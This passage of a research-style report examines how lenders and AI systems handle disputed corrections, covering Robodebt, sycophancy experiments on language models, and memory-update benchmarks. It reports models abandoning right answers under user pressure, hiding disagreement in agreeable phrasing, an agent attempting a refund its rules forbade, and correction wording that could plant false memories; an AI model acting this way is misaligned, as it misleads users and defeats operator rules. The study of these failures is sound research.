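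A lender could adapt the method to corrections. If borrowers whose recorded incomes it had corrected upwards repaid no better than similar borrowers recorded at the old, lower incomes, many of the corrections were probably false. The lender would have to wait to see how the loans were repaid, and it would learn nothing about applicants it had turned down. It would also get only an overall rate of false corrections, which could help it decide how strictly to check requests but wouldn't justify accusing any individual.

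### Robodebt: when the person had to disprove the record

Australia's Robodebt scheme used third-party records but still produced false debts on a huge scale. From 2015 to 2019 the welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the income people on benefits had reported every two weeks with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures appeared to conflict, Centrelink asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply or could not provide enough detail, Centrelink's software spread the annual income evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

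For example, a person might be unemployed for half the year, then find a job and earn A$26,000 in the other half. They truthfully report no income for the 13 fortnights in which they receive benefits. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the software calculates that they failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. The employer's figure is correct, and so is everything the person reported. The error comes from using an annual total to estimate income in particular fortnights.

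To disprove the debt, people needed payslips or bank statements showing what they had earned each fortnight. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some had to find documents more than five years old, possibly from employers that no longer existed. Before Robodebt, Centrelink's staff had often used the agency's legal powers to get this information from employers, but the scheme moved the work to people who had no such powers.

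Many people never answered, some because they had moved and did not receive the letter. In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing after explaining. That figure is of little use for estimating how many of those who did not reply owed nothing, because nobody had checked their debts.

Under American credit reporting law, a bureau has to remove a disputed entry if the lender does not answer, whereas a Centrelink recipient who did not answer got a debt. A lender has staff and records, and losing one entry does it little harm, while a wrong debt can be a disaster for somebody living on benefits. It makes more sense to put the burden of proof on the side that can check more easily and would be harmed less by losing.

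The scheme began to collapse in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated for one recipient, Deanna Amato, was not valid. In 2021 the judge approving a class action settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

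In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can demand documents and question witnesses, called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

### What an experiment on corrections could add

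The Royal Commission could find out who had known about the legal problem, which no experiment would have revealed. But it had no comparison group, so it could not measure how many more people would have cleared their names if Centrelink had asked employers for the payslips itself. It also could not work out how many recipients had underreported their income, though some surely had. The Danish and Kenyan researchers assigned audits and disclosure at random, so they could measure the effects, but they did not vary who had to prove an error. Colombia's records come from a real programme with far higher stakes than a researcher could ethically create, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the cheating.

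A company that handles corrections with software could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. For a random half of the requests to change an income, it would fetch the payroll record itself, with the person's permission. For the other half, it would ask the person to send proof. It would then check a random sample of requests from both groups, including abandoned ones, against original documents. This would measure false acceptances and false refusals under each rule, and how many people with true corrections give up when they have to find the evidence themselves. To avoid repeating Robodebt's harm, the company should suspend any adverse decision until it has finished checking.

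Results from one setting may not hold in another. The Kenyan cost estimates assume that a person sends each text message, and a program that sends them automatically would make that behaviour even easier to fake. Colombia's investigators found identical answers partly because somebody had not bothered to vary them, which now takes almost no effort with a language model. Payroll records should remain more reliable, provided the software requests them for the right dates, because a better-written request does not change what the employer reported.

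## Experiments on whether language models accept true corrections and refuse false ones

A lender could have a language model read each correction request, compare it with the file and decide whether to change the entry. The model would have to weigh what it learned in training, the documents provided and the person's claim. In the case of the borrower whose card payment the bank misdirected, the bank's ledger shows no payment, but the borrower says there was one. The model's training covers how credit cards work but not this particular payment. Always relying on the ledger would leave the mistake in place, while accepting every borrower's claim would let anyone erase a real default.

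Researchers have mostly studied an easier problem, in which a model answers a general-knowledge question and the user says the answer is wrong. They call it sycophancy when the model changes a correct answer to agree with the user.

### Whether training for approval is to blame

Developers train assistants partly by having people compare two answers and making the preferred kind more likely. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree. *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that early research traced sycophancy partly to such judgments. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too flattering and agreeable, according to *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025).

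Newer evidence suggests that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After training on example conversations but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This may not hold for large commercial assistants, whose intermediate versions outsiders cannot test.

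In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy is an excess of a useful behavior, revising an answer when new information arrives. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. A user's false claim swayed the models about as much when they were told that only a grader would see the answer as when they were told that the user would. This counts against the idea that models agree just to please whoever is reading, although a habit learned from approval could persist when the user won't see the answer.

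### Why one rate is not enough

In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when asked "are you sure?", according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). That figure doesn't distinguish changes from right to wrong from changes from wrong to right. In *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), models gave way to the user in about 58% of cases, but most of those changes were from wrong to right, according to *PARROT* (2025).

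A test of whether models respond correctly to correction requests needs both true and false requests. If it contained only false ones, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. *FIGS* (2026) makes this criticism of SYCON Bench, a test in which the user keeps disagreeing but never offers a valid reason. Suppose a lender receives 600 true correction requests and 400 false ones. A model that always refuses would wrongly reject all 600 true requests, while one that always yields would wrongly accept all 400 false ones.

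Shapira and colleagues gave models suggested answers, half right and half wrong. When the suggestions came from the user, Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. These averages combine right and wrong suggestions, so they are not false-acceptance rates. They do suggest that Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions partly because it resisted suggestions in general.

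### Both rates, measured together

Several experiments of 2026 report how often models put wrong answers right and how often they abandoned right ones:

- Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how long the model's next reply could be.
- Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, challenged right answers by naming a wrong one ("I think the answer is…"), and wrong answers with a reference note containing evidence.
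- Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer.
- Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed each model six simulated colleagues who all gave the same answer.

| Experiment | Models | Wrong answers put right | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, short replies | Qwen3-4B | 12% | 8% |
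| Lee, long replies | Qwen3-4B | 43% | 14% |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 71% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 54% | 17% |
| Kim and Flanigan, factual questions | GPT-4o | 21% | 6% |
| Kim and Flanigan, factual questions | Average of nine models | 40% | 32% |
| Qu and colleagues | Average of four small open models | 52% | 63% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other, because the questions and messages differ. Qu and colleagues' comparison is also slightly biased against corrections, since the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Most of these models are small, and GPT-4o is old.

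Lee gives a rule for whether pushback improves accuracy overall. If a is the share of answers that were right at the start, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak. Qwen3-4B started with 66% right. With long replies, it gained 0.34 × 43.2% and lost 0.66 × 13.6%, a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. At the same rates, it would have lost about 8 points if 90% of its answers had been right at the start. Lee's simulated user challenged every answer, but real users presumably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones.

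Longer replies helped because the model could work through the question again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result for a commercial model. Six models answered arithmetic problems, and a simulated user then contradicted their answers. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. It often redid the calculation, and when it did, it usually reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any new calculation.

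How often a model changes its answer also depends on how the user challenges it. On moral questions, where Huang and Zhang did not score answers as right or wrong, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. A lender that tested a model with only one kind of complaint could easily misjudge the model.

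### Evidence that anyone can type

Ma and colleagues also presented the same notes as the user's own opinion, starting with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note". The share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B corrected fell from 61% to 54%, and for Qwen3-8B it fell from 54% to 40%. Some caution about a user's opinion is sensible, but both versions came in a message from the user, so someone could make a false claim more credible just by calling it a reference note.

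Shapira and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models. The models were particularly likely to accept a wrong answer from a lookup tool they had called, but most were nearly as likely to accept it when the user only said that the tool had returned it. In *SycEval*, models corrected their wrong answers most often after simple objections and abandoned right answers most often after objections with citations.

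The software around the model could help by recording where each piece of information came from. If it fetches a payroll record directly from the employer, it can label the record as coming from the employer and label everything in the applicant's message as unconfirmed. This would help only if the model took the labels into account, which these experiments did not test.

### Who can know whether a claim is true

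How much weight a user's word deserves depends on what the claim is about.

| Type of claim | Example | Who can know | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | "I'd rather get email than phone calls" | The user | Accept it after confirming who is asking |
| Facts about the user that records could confirm | "I earn $45,000, not $30,000" | The user and the employer | Check the payroll record, and look for a second source if the user disputes it |
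| Facts about other people | "My ex-husband earns more than he says" | The other person and their employer | Leave that person's file alone until there is independent evidence |
| Facts about the world | "Bruch wrote that concerto" | Anyone with a good source | Check the source |

None of the experiments above compares all four. Nearly all of them use facts about the world, which the model may have learned in training. It cannot have learned an ordinary applicant's income in training, and it cannot work it out by reasoning for longer.

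Kim and Flanigan's results on moral questions suggest how models behave when they have nothing reliable to check a claim against. The nine models corrected 37% of their wrong answers and abandoned 37% of their right ones, which Kim and Flanigan call a failure to tell helpful pressure from harmful pressure. But the models' first answers matched the official ones only about half the time, no better than chance on questions with two options, so one would expect roughly equal rates. A model that has only an applicant's word about their income would be in much the same position.

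Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models under pressure from other AI models instead of users. On subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer, asking it to reason first raised the share of right answers it kept by 7 percentage points and the share of true corrections it accepted by 10. On subjects that depend on memory, reasoning made no clear difference to either.

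On a test of obscure facts, the models accepted 94% of true corrections but kept only 18% of their right answers when false corrections contradicted them. They gave way more often on numbers (78%) and dates (74%) than on people's names (60%). This is worrying because disputes about credit files are largely about amounts and dates. However, a model handling a dispute could consult the file, whereas these models had only their memory.

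### Training models to do both

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to keep right answers and accept right corrections. They had two small models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. Training then favoured the higher-scoring of two alternatives, using a balanced mix of examples where the model should resist and where it should give way.

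These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B on new debates:

| Training | Right answers kept | Right corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training this model only to resist false corrections did not even help it keep its right answers, perhaps because it sometimes learned to refuse to answer. Training it to resist false corrections and accept true ones improved both rates.

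The method may not transfer to personal records. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied a smaller model trained this way, they could predict with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch answers, based on the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the proposed one. Plausibility is a good guide in trivia, where the right answer often appeared in the model's training data. But an income of $45,000 is about as plausible as one of $30,000, and someone lying about their income can choose a plausible figure.

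Later work has had mixed results. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models trained on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65% to 80% and still resisted false claims well. Ma and colleagues trained four models both to accept valid corrections and to resist false ones, but no model improved at both on all four sets of questions.

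One reason may be that the two behaviours depend partly on the same mechanisms. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small open models and set them to zero. The models gave in to users less, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources.

Telling a model to be careful also makes it accept fewer right corrections. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest published prompt that Hussain and Nielbo tested helped models keep 8 points more of their right answers, but they accepted 15 points fewer right corrections. Hussain and Nielbo also wrote their own prompt, which asked models to judge each answer on its merits. With it, models kept 5 points more of their right answers and accepted 11 points fewer right corrections. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up the answer would improve both rates, but they did not test this.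 Access to the payroll record would probably help a lender more than a better-worded instruction.

### When the user gains from a false correction

Few tests cover AI agents that handle money or customer accounts, and none of those described here measures both how often agents accept false corrections and how often they refuse true ones when customers may lie. One example in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) comes close. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's rules forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though the rule was in its instructions, but a separate program compared the request with the order record and blocked it. This is a good reason to enforce some rules outside the model, but the customer was asking for a forbidden payment, not disputing a fact.

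*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes 112 customer-service cases, including billing disputes, health-insurance claims and debt collection. The customer is entitled to what they ask for in 64 cases, and the agent should refuse in the other 48. This mix is useful for measuring both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, but the test is designed to detect lies told by agents, not by customers.

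Other researchers study forged documents. *DocShield* (2026) introduces a collection of forged receipts, contracts and official notices, and tests whether software can detect the forgery, find the altered text and explain what is wrong. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) examines whether lending staff can detect altered documents. Detecting forgeries is only part of checking a claim, because a genuine document can support a false claim. For example, an applicant might send a real payslip from a job that has since ended.

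A better test would use invented applicants whose true circumstances the researchers know. Two applicants could each have an income of $30,000 on file and send the same message saying they earn $45,000, when only one of them does. The model could then tell them apart only by checking their claims. A third applicant with the same file and message could earn $40,000, so both the file and the correction would be wrong. Some applicants would send genuine documents, some forged ones and some none.

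The model should be able to look up payroll records, but some of those records should be wrong or cover the wrong dates. Otherwise a model that always trusted the employer would get a perfect score. Researchers would also need to count how often the model asks honest people for more proof, since a model could avoid accepting false corrections by always asking for another document. The simulated liars should be able to change their story after a refusal, as real ones would.

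The test should also check whether applicants understand the model's answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often hide disagreement behind agreeable and indirect phrasing. An applicant who got such a reply might think the lender had made the correction, and so never send the payslip that would have proved the correction was right.

Finally, the test would need many cases. A model that refused all 100 false requests in a test could still plausibly accept as many as 3% of false requests in use. At that rate, a lender that received 10,000 false requests a year might accept 300.

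## Tests of how a correction spreads through memory and retrieval

A correction that an assistant accepts can still fail to change what it does. Suppose a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Austin. The assistant answers "Austin" when asked where the user lives, but still suggests things to do in Seattle when asked for weekend ideas. Sun and He (2026) illustrate this problem with a similar move in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*.

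### Three questions about one fact

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with 400 invented chat histories, some as long as a novel. In each, a later remark makes an earlier one out of date, but the user doesn't point this out. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as in the move to Austin. In the other half, the later remark concerns a different fact that affects the first, as when a user who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg.

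The test uses three prompts for each history. The first is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day, which is based on the old fact. The third is a request for a commute plan for the week that mentions neither remark, so a good answer depends on the assistant using the new fact unprompted.

| | Direct question | False premise | Behaviour | All |
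|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 16% |
| LightMem (memory software) | 37% | 1% | 16% | 18% |
| CUPMem (memory software) | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68% |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 received the whole history as input. The two memory systems stored it first, then answered with GPT-4o-mini, an older model that scored only 9% on its own. Newer models may well do better, but even the best model in the test often accepted a false premise about a fact it could report correctly when asked.

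LightMem retrieved the new remark for 78% of the false-premise questions, but 99% of its answers in those cases were still wrong, so most of its failures were not search failures. When the new remark first arrived, the old entry was among the three closest matches 60% of the time, but the software marked only about 3% of those old entries as needing an update. The unmarked entries stayed in memory alongside the new remarks.

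Chao and colleagues built CUPMem as a remedy. When a remark arrives, it labels each related entry as still valid, out of date, replaced or unknown. It also checks entries the remark affects only indirectly, so a remark about a move leads it to recheck the commute. CUPMem answered nearly all the direct questions correctly but got most of the behaviour questions wrong.

### Where an old fact can survive

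The old fact can persist in at least six places, and each needs a different repair.

| Place | Example | What changing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | The chat in which the user mentioned Seattle | Mark the passage as outdated or wrong, or delete it |
| Search index | The entry that lets software find that chat | Remove the entry, or filter it out of searches |
| Summaries | "Enjoys Seattle's weekend markets" | Rewrite the summary from the corrected sources |
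| Derived values | The user's time zone | Recompute it from the current address |
| Cached state | A model's saved reading of the user's file | Build it again from the corrected file |
| Model weights | A public figure's home city, learned in training | Retrain or edit the model |

If a developer fixes only one of these, the mistake can easily return. For instance, if the software rewrites a summary but leaves the old chat unmarked, the next routine summary may include Seattle again. *PLACEMEM* (2026) describes a prototype that links each stored fact to the summaries, index entries and cached state made from it, so that one correction can invalidate them all. The prototype can't reach copies that other companies hold, so correcting those depends on the legal duties to notify recipients.

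### Replacing a fact or dating it

The simplest repair is to overwrite the old entry. The alternative is to keep both versions, record when each was valid, and have searches return only the current one.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested both approaches on real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. A store that kept every version and searched by similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions. In the Sagan example, both versions mention him and a team, so they match the question about equally well.

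Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 93% of the time, up from 46%. But the answering model still received both versions, without their dates. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61% to 68%.

A closer comparison isolates the harm done by old versions left in a store. Two stores returned the same first result for every question, but one also returned old versions further down. Qwen answered 98% of the questions correctly using the store that returned no old versions and 33% using the one that did. When Murshed showed it the year of each statement, it got 98% with both. Showing dates is therefore a simple fix, provided that the store has correct dates.

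Both approaches depend on recognising that two statements are about the same fact. Software that looked for a person's exact full name put the current version first 97% of the time when every statement used that name, but only 17% of the time when later statements used short forms such as a surname. Approximate name matching, applied to both the stored statements and the question, kept the figure at 83%.

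Commercial and open-source memory products failed in different ways. Graphiti, which dates facts, usually marked the old version as invalid, but its default search ignored the mark and put the current version first only 35% of the time. Putting valid facts first raised that to 83%. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes another product, Mem0, as overwriting or deleting conflicting facts. Murshed found that a later release lacked the step that compared new facts with old ones, so a developer could lose this protection by upgrading.

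ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt, was the riskiest approach. Whenever a statement arrives, ERASE retrieves the five most similar stored facts and asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, Qwen answered 98% of a sample of 150 questions correctly from the updated facts. When the smaller Qwen made them, ERASE also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement had not mentioned. For 13% of the questions, no version of the fact appeared in the search results.

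Dating an entry is safer because the software can undo a mistaken match, but the usual date, which marks when a fact stopped being true, is wrong for correcting an error. The user did live in Seattle until the move, but the borrower whose payment the bank misdirected was never late, so an entry that reads "late until May" would still be false. The store needs separate dates for when a fact was true and when the system recorded it as true. It could then show that the system listed the payment as late from April to May, although the payment was never late. StaleBench leaves out corrections of this kind, and STALE also concerns facts that were once true.

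### Values that no record states

A memory store can hold a wrong conclusion even if every entry is correctly dated. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks how many of their three business trips are abroad. A later message cancels one foreign hotel and books another in the employee's home country. The correct answer falls from three to two, although the message mentions neither the count nor whether any trip is abroad.

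Gao and colleagues generated ten such histories about travel expenses, shopping and university degrees, with 4,692 events and 1,503 questions in total. They used logical rules to calculate every correct answer before turning the events into ordinary text, so they did not need a model to judge the answers.

Four memory systems answered 30% to 48% of the questions correctly. BM25, a simple keyword search that retrieved the original text, reached 58% with the same answering model. That model scored 80% when it was given the whole history and 96% when it was given only the relevant events.

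This comparison is less unfavorable to the memory systems than it seems, because keyword search gave the model much more text to read. Answering all the questions with keyword search cost about $74, compared with $9 to $38 for the memory systems. On 400 questions where both were limited to the same amount of text, Mem0 scored 77% and the best keyword search 79%. But the memory systems had processed the history in advance, which should have given them an advantage.

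Gao and colleagues also asked the same questions at five points as each history grew. When a new event stated the new answer, the memory systems updated 82% of the answers they had previously got right. When the change followed only indirectly, as with the hotel, they updated 41%. Keyword search updated 75% and 61%, respectively. These figures come from 106 changes, only 18 of which were stated directly, but the memory systems' gap is large. It probably arises because they had stored conclusions without recording what those conclusions depended on.

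In 61% to 85% of the wrong answers, a memory system did not retrieve some needed intermediate fact for the original question but could supply it when asked directly, so splitting a question into its parts can help. Rules were harder to recover. When asked directly for a rule, such as which expenses a company reimburses, Mem0 supplied it 17% of the time and LightMem 8%. A lender that changes its definition of income needs to store the new definition as carefully as the payslips.

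### Detecting a change and repairing the value

A stored conclusion can be wrong after a correction because the software never detected the change, or because it detected it but computed the wrong new value. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures these failures separately. It simulates a year of one person's emails, calendar, contacts and tasks, from which the software derives 48 values. Six depend on the person's own definitions, such as defining "important contacts" as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

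The researchers then change a record, delete one, or change a definition. The share of affected values that are right afterwards is

(1 − m)r + ma,

where m is the share of changes the software misses, r is the share of recomputed values that are right, and a is the share that are right among the values it did not flag.

After a definition changed, software that never flagged old values got 7.5% of the affected values right, while software that flagged nearly all of them and asked Qwen3.5-9B for new values got 6.7% right. Flagging did not help because the model could not do the calculation. When ordinary code recomputed the values instead, flagging raised the share that were right from 62% to 100%. The share was fairly high even without flagging because new records sometimes triggered a correct recalculation.

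Stronger models can do this repair themselves. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 every relevant record, it recomputed 92% of the changed values correctly, compared with 97% for ordinary code, but it had to read up to 44,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each value. It is usually better to have a model write a small program once for each definition, then run that program whenever the data changes. Qwen's programs closed most of the gap between its direct answers and exact calculation.

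Watching only the records that a model cited when it derived a value missed 17% of the affected values after records changed and 32% after definitions changed. For example, if the model cited meetings with Ana and Ben when it derived a list of important contacts, new meetings with Dan may put him on the list without changing any cited record. Watching the whole calendar catches these cases, but it also flagged more than 99% of the values that had not changed, so the software recomputed almost everything.

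### One correction and its reversal

Truth maintenance, a technique from the 1970s, is more selective. The software stores the reasons for each conclusion and revisits the conclusion when one of them no longer holds. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapt the technique to conversations, where people seldom state what depends on what.

Their system, StateGraph, looks for likely links between stored facts and uses a model to judge whether the second fact would still hold if the first were no longer valid. The link is strict if the second fact would fail, and weak if it would become doubtful or if other evidence already supports it. If nothing would change, StateGraph discards the link. *TRACE* (2026) uses a similar check so that a new fact doesn't cancel an older one that is merely related to it. For example, a new destination can cancel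 an itinerary, but a later chat about train travel does not.

Applied to a correction, the method works roughly like this:

1. Save the new value and its source, and keep the old value with a note of why it was withdrawn.
2. Follow the links from the changed fact to everything that depends on it.
3. Keep a dependent value if other evidence still supports it, mark it for recomputation if it has lost a strict support, and flag it as uncertain if it has lost a weak one and has no other support.
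4. Recompute the marked values, starting with those closest to the changed fact.
5. Hold any planned action that relied on a withdrawn fact.

An invented lender starts each borrower's score at 720, then subtracts 80 points for each late payment and 20 for each credit card over half its limit. It approves anyone who scores at least 630. Its file shows the misdirected March payment as late. The borrower sends a receipt, and the lender corrects the entry. The borrower then pays down a card. A month later, the bank discovers that the receipt was for a different account and that the March payment really was late.

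| | At first | After the correction | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| March payment | Late | On time | Late |
| Late payments | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cards over half their limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 620 | 700 | 640 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

The correction affects the count of late payments, then the score, then the decision. It does not affect the card balance, which has its own source. A note that the borrower "may be short of money" is based on both the late payment and the card, so a person should review it. The software should hold any warning letter the lender had planned to send about March.

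The software should treat the reversal as another correction and recompute from the current facts. Restoring an old copy of the file would also undo the card payment, which would bring back the score of 620 and lead the lender to wrongly refuse the borrower. The software should not automatically revive the warning letter, because the borrower may have paid the March bill by now. If the lender had overwritten the first entry without keeping its source, staff might not know what the receipt had changed.

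Recomputation can wait until a value is needed. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes Adapton, an older system that marks affected values as "dirty" and updates them on demand. This saves work if most of those values are never requested, but every program that reads the data must check for the mark and not treat a dirty value as current.

On 50 test cases written by Wang and colleagues, StateGraph was better than their own version of CUPMem at finding the affected facts while sparing the rest. It led by 7 percentage points for facts one link away and by 26 points for facts three or more links away. The lead would be expected to grow with distance if following links helps, but the test is small and comes from StateGraph's developers. StateGraph took about 92 seconds per case, twice as long as ordinary retrieval.

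A lender has an easier task than a chat assistant because its own program can log every input as it computes the score, so the lender doesn't need a model to guess the links.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

These methods assume that the correction is true. In *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the memory software can also store a claim without believing it. Their system, MemTact, keeps accepted facts, pending claims, and a history of replaced facts and rejected claims in three separate ledgers. It handles each new claim with one of five actions:

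| Action | When it fits | New claim | Accepted fact on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | The claim is new and well supported | Accepted | Unchanged |
| Revise | The claim is well supported and replaces a fact | Accepted | Moved to history |
| Ignore | The file already contains the claim | Discarded | Unchanged |
| Reject | Evidence contradicts the claim | Kept as rejected | Unchanged |
| Defer | The evidence does not settle it | Kept as pending | Unchanged |

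If an applicant with an income of $30,000 on file claims to earn $45,000 but sends no proof, the software should defer a decision. If a payroll record then confirms the claim, the software should revise the file. If the payroll record shows $30,000, the software should reject the claim but keep a note of it in case the applicant later proves that the payroll record was wrong.

Deferring the claim leaves the old income in use, so the applicant could still lose the loan while the lender checks. The GDPR's right to restrict the use of disputed data gives more protection. A lender could combine the two by deferring the claim and postponing any refusal that depends on it.

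To train MemTact, Xiao and colleagues run all five actions on copies of the same memory and compare each result with the correct one. Training gives more probability to actions whose results are closer to correct. The model therefore learns the difference between rejecting and deferring a claim, which it could not learn if only the accepted facts were compared.

The test of MemTact used 542 updates held out from MemTransit, a collection of 5,422 labelled updates. MemTact produced exactly the right memory 66% of the time, compared with 55% to 63% for five other methods using the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. About 25% of what it wrote to the accepted ledger did not belong there. It wrote to that ledger about as often as it should have, so it must also have missed or misstated roughly a quarter of the claims it should have accepted. Both error rates are much too high for a lender to let MemTact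 change files unsupervised. Mem0 did slightly better than MemTact on questions that depended on updated facts.

### Checking the answer before sending it

A correct memory does not guarantee a correct answer, so Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, also checks the draft answer. The obvious method is to list the draft's claims and compare each with memory. When GPT-5.5 did this, it caught the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and in all answers to false-premise questions, but in only 38% of open-ended answers. An open-ended answer can rely on an outdated assumption without stating it, as when a list of Seattle markets assumes that the user still lives there.

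StateAuditor therefore also works from a list of changed facts, checking whether the draft fits the current value of each. If the user's home has changed from Seattle to Austin, it checks whether the weekend plan would suit somebody in Austin and has the answer rewritten if not. Before relying on a change, it confirms that the quotations for the old and new facts appear in memory and that the new one is later.

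On the STALE questions, this raised accuracy from 40% without any check to 74%. It added about five seconds to an answer and cost about $0.34 for each set of three questions. But it also triggered rewrites in 80% of cases where nothing had changed, mostly to add unnecessary questions for the user. A version that made only firm repairs triggered rewrites in 3% of those cases and still scored 72%, so it looks like a better choice for most assistants. However, StateAuditor brought no clear improvement on a harder set of 120 cases.

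The check on quotations also cannot establish whether a statement is true or whether it replaces the old one. Sun and He tested it on 290 changes in which the newer quotation was genuine but did not replace the older fact, and it accepted all of them. An applicant's false claim of a higher income would pass too, because it is a genuine and newer quotation from the applicant.

### Saved readings of a file

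Developers sometimes save the numbers a model computes while reading a long file so that it does not have to read the file again for every question. These numbers are harder to correct than text. Shepard (2026) explains in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* that the numbers stored for each word depend on the words before it, so changing one early word can affect everything after it.

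A system can save computation by keeping the model's reading of the old file and adding the correction beside it, instead of rereading the corrected file. Shepard tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions that required combining two facts. He kept only questions that the model answered wrongly with the outdated file and correctly with the corrected one, so a perfect method would have fixed them all. A single correction in ordinary wording fixed about a third. When the correction was mixed with 511 updates about other facts, it fixed 9%, or 24% if the software first picked out the relevant updates. Results were better for questions about a single fact, but even the best was 20 points below rereading the corrected file.

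The wording of a correction strongly affected whether the model adopted it. Corrections that repeated the question they answered fixed more than 90% of the errors. But when Shepard put a false value in the same wording, the model adopted it 88% of the time, so an attacker could use that wording to plant false memories.

Rebuilding is more reliable, and for something as short as a credit report it takes little compute, since the model only has to reread the corrected text. Compressed readings take more because they need training. Shepard added 13 patient records to one of these, one after another. Training only on each new record took a fifteenth as much compute as starting afresh, but the final accuracy of 38% was not clearly better than the 35% from never updating. Mixing in half of the older training material each time gave 52% accuracy with about half the compute of starting afresh. A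 lender using that approach would have to correct the older material first, or each rebuild would teach the model the mistake again.

These results come almost entirely from one small model released in 2024. A brief check on another model gave clearly higher success rates, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

### Facts in a model's weights

Weight-editing methods are meant to change one fact without retraining the whole model. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats one weight matrix, W, in a middle layer of the network as a lookup table. If k is the internal pattern that represents a person, and v is the pattern that leads the model to state the new fact about them, ROME changes W so that Wk = v while disturbing the results for other patterns as little as possible. A follow-up method in 2023 made thousands of edits at once.

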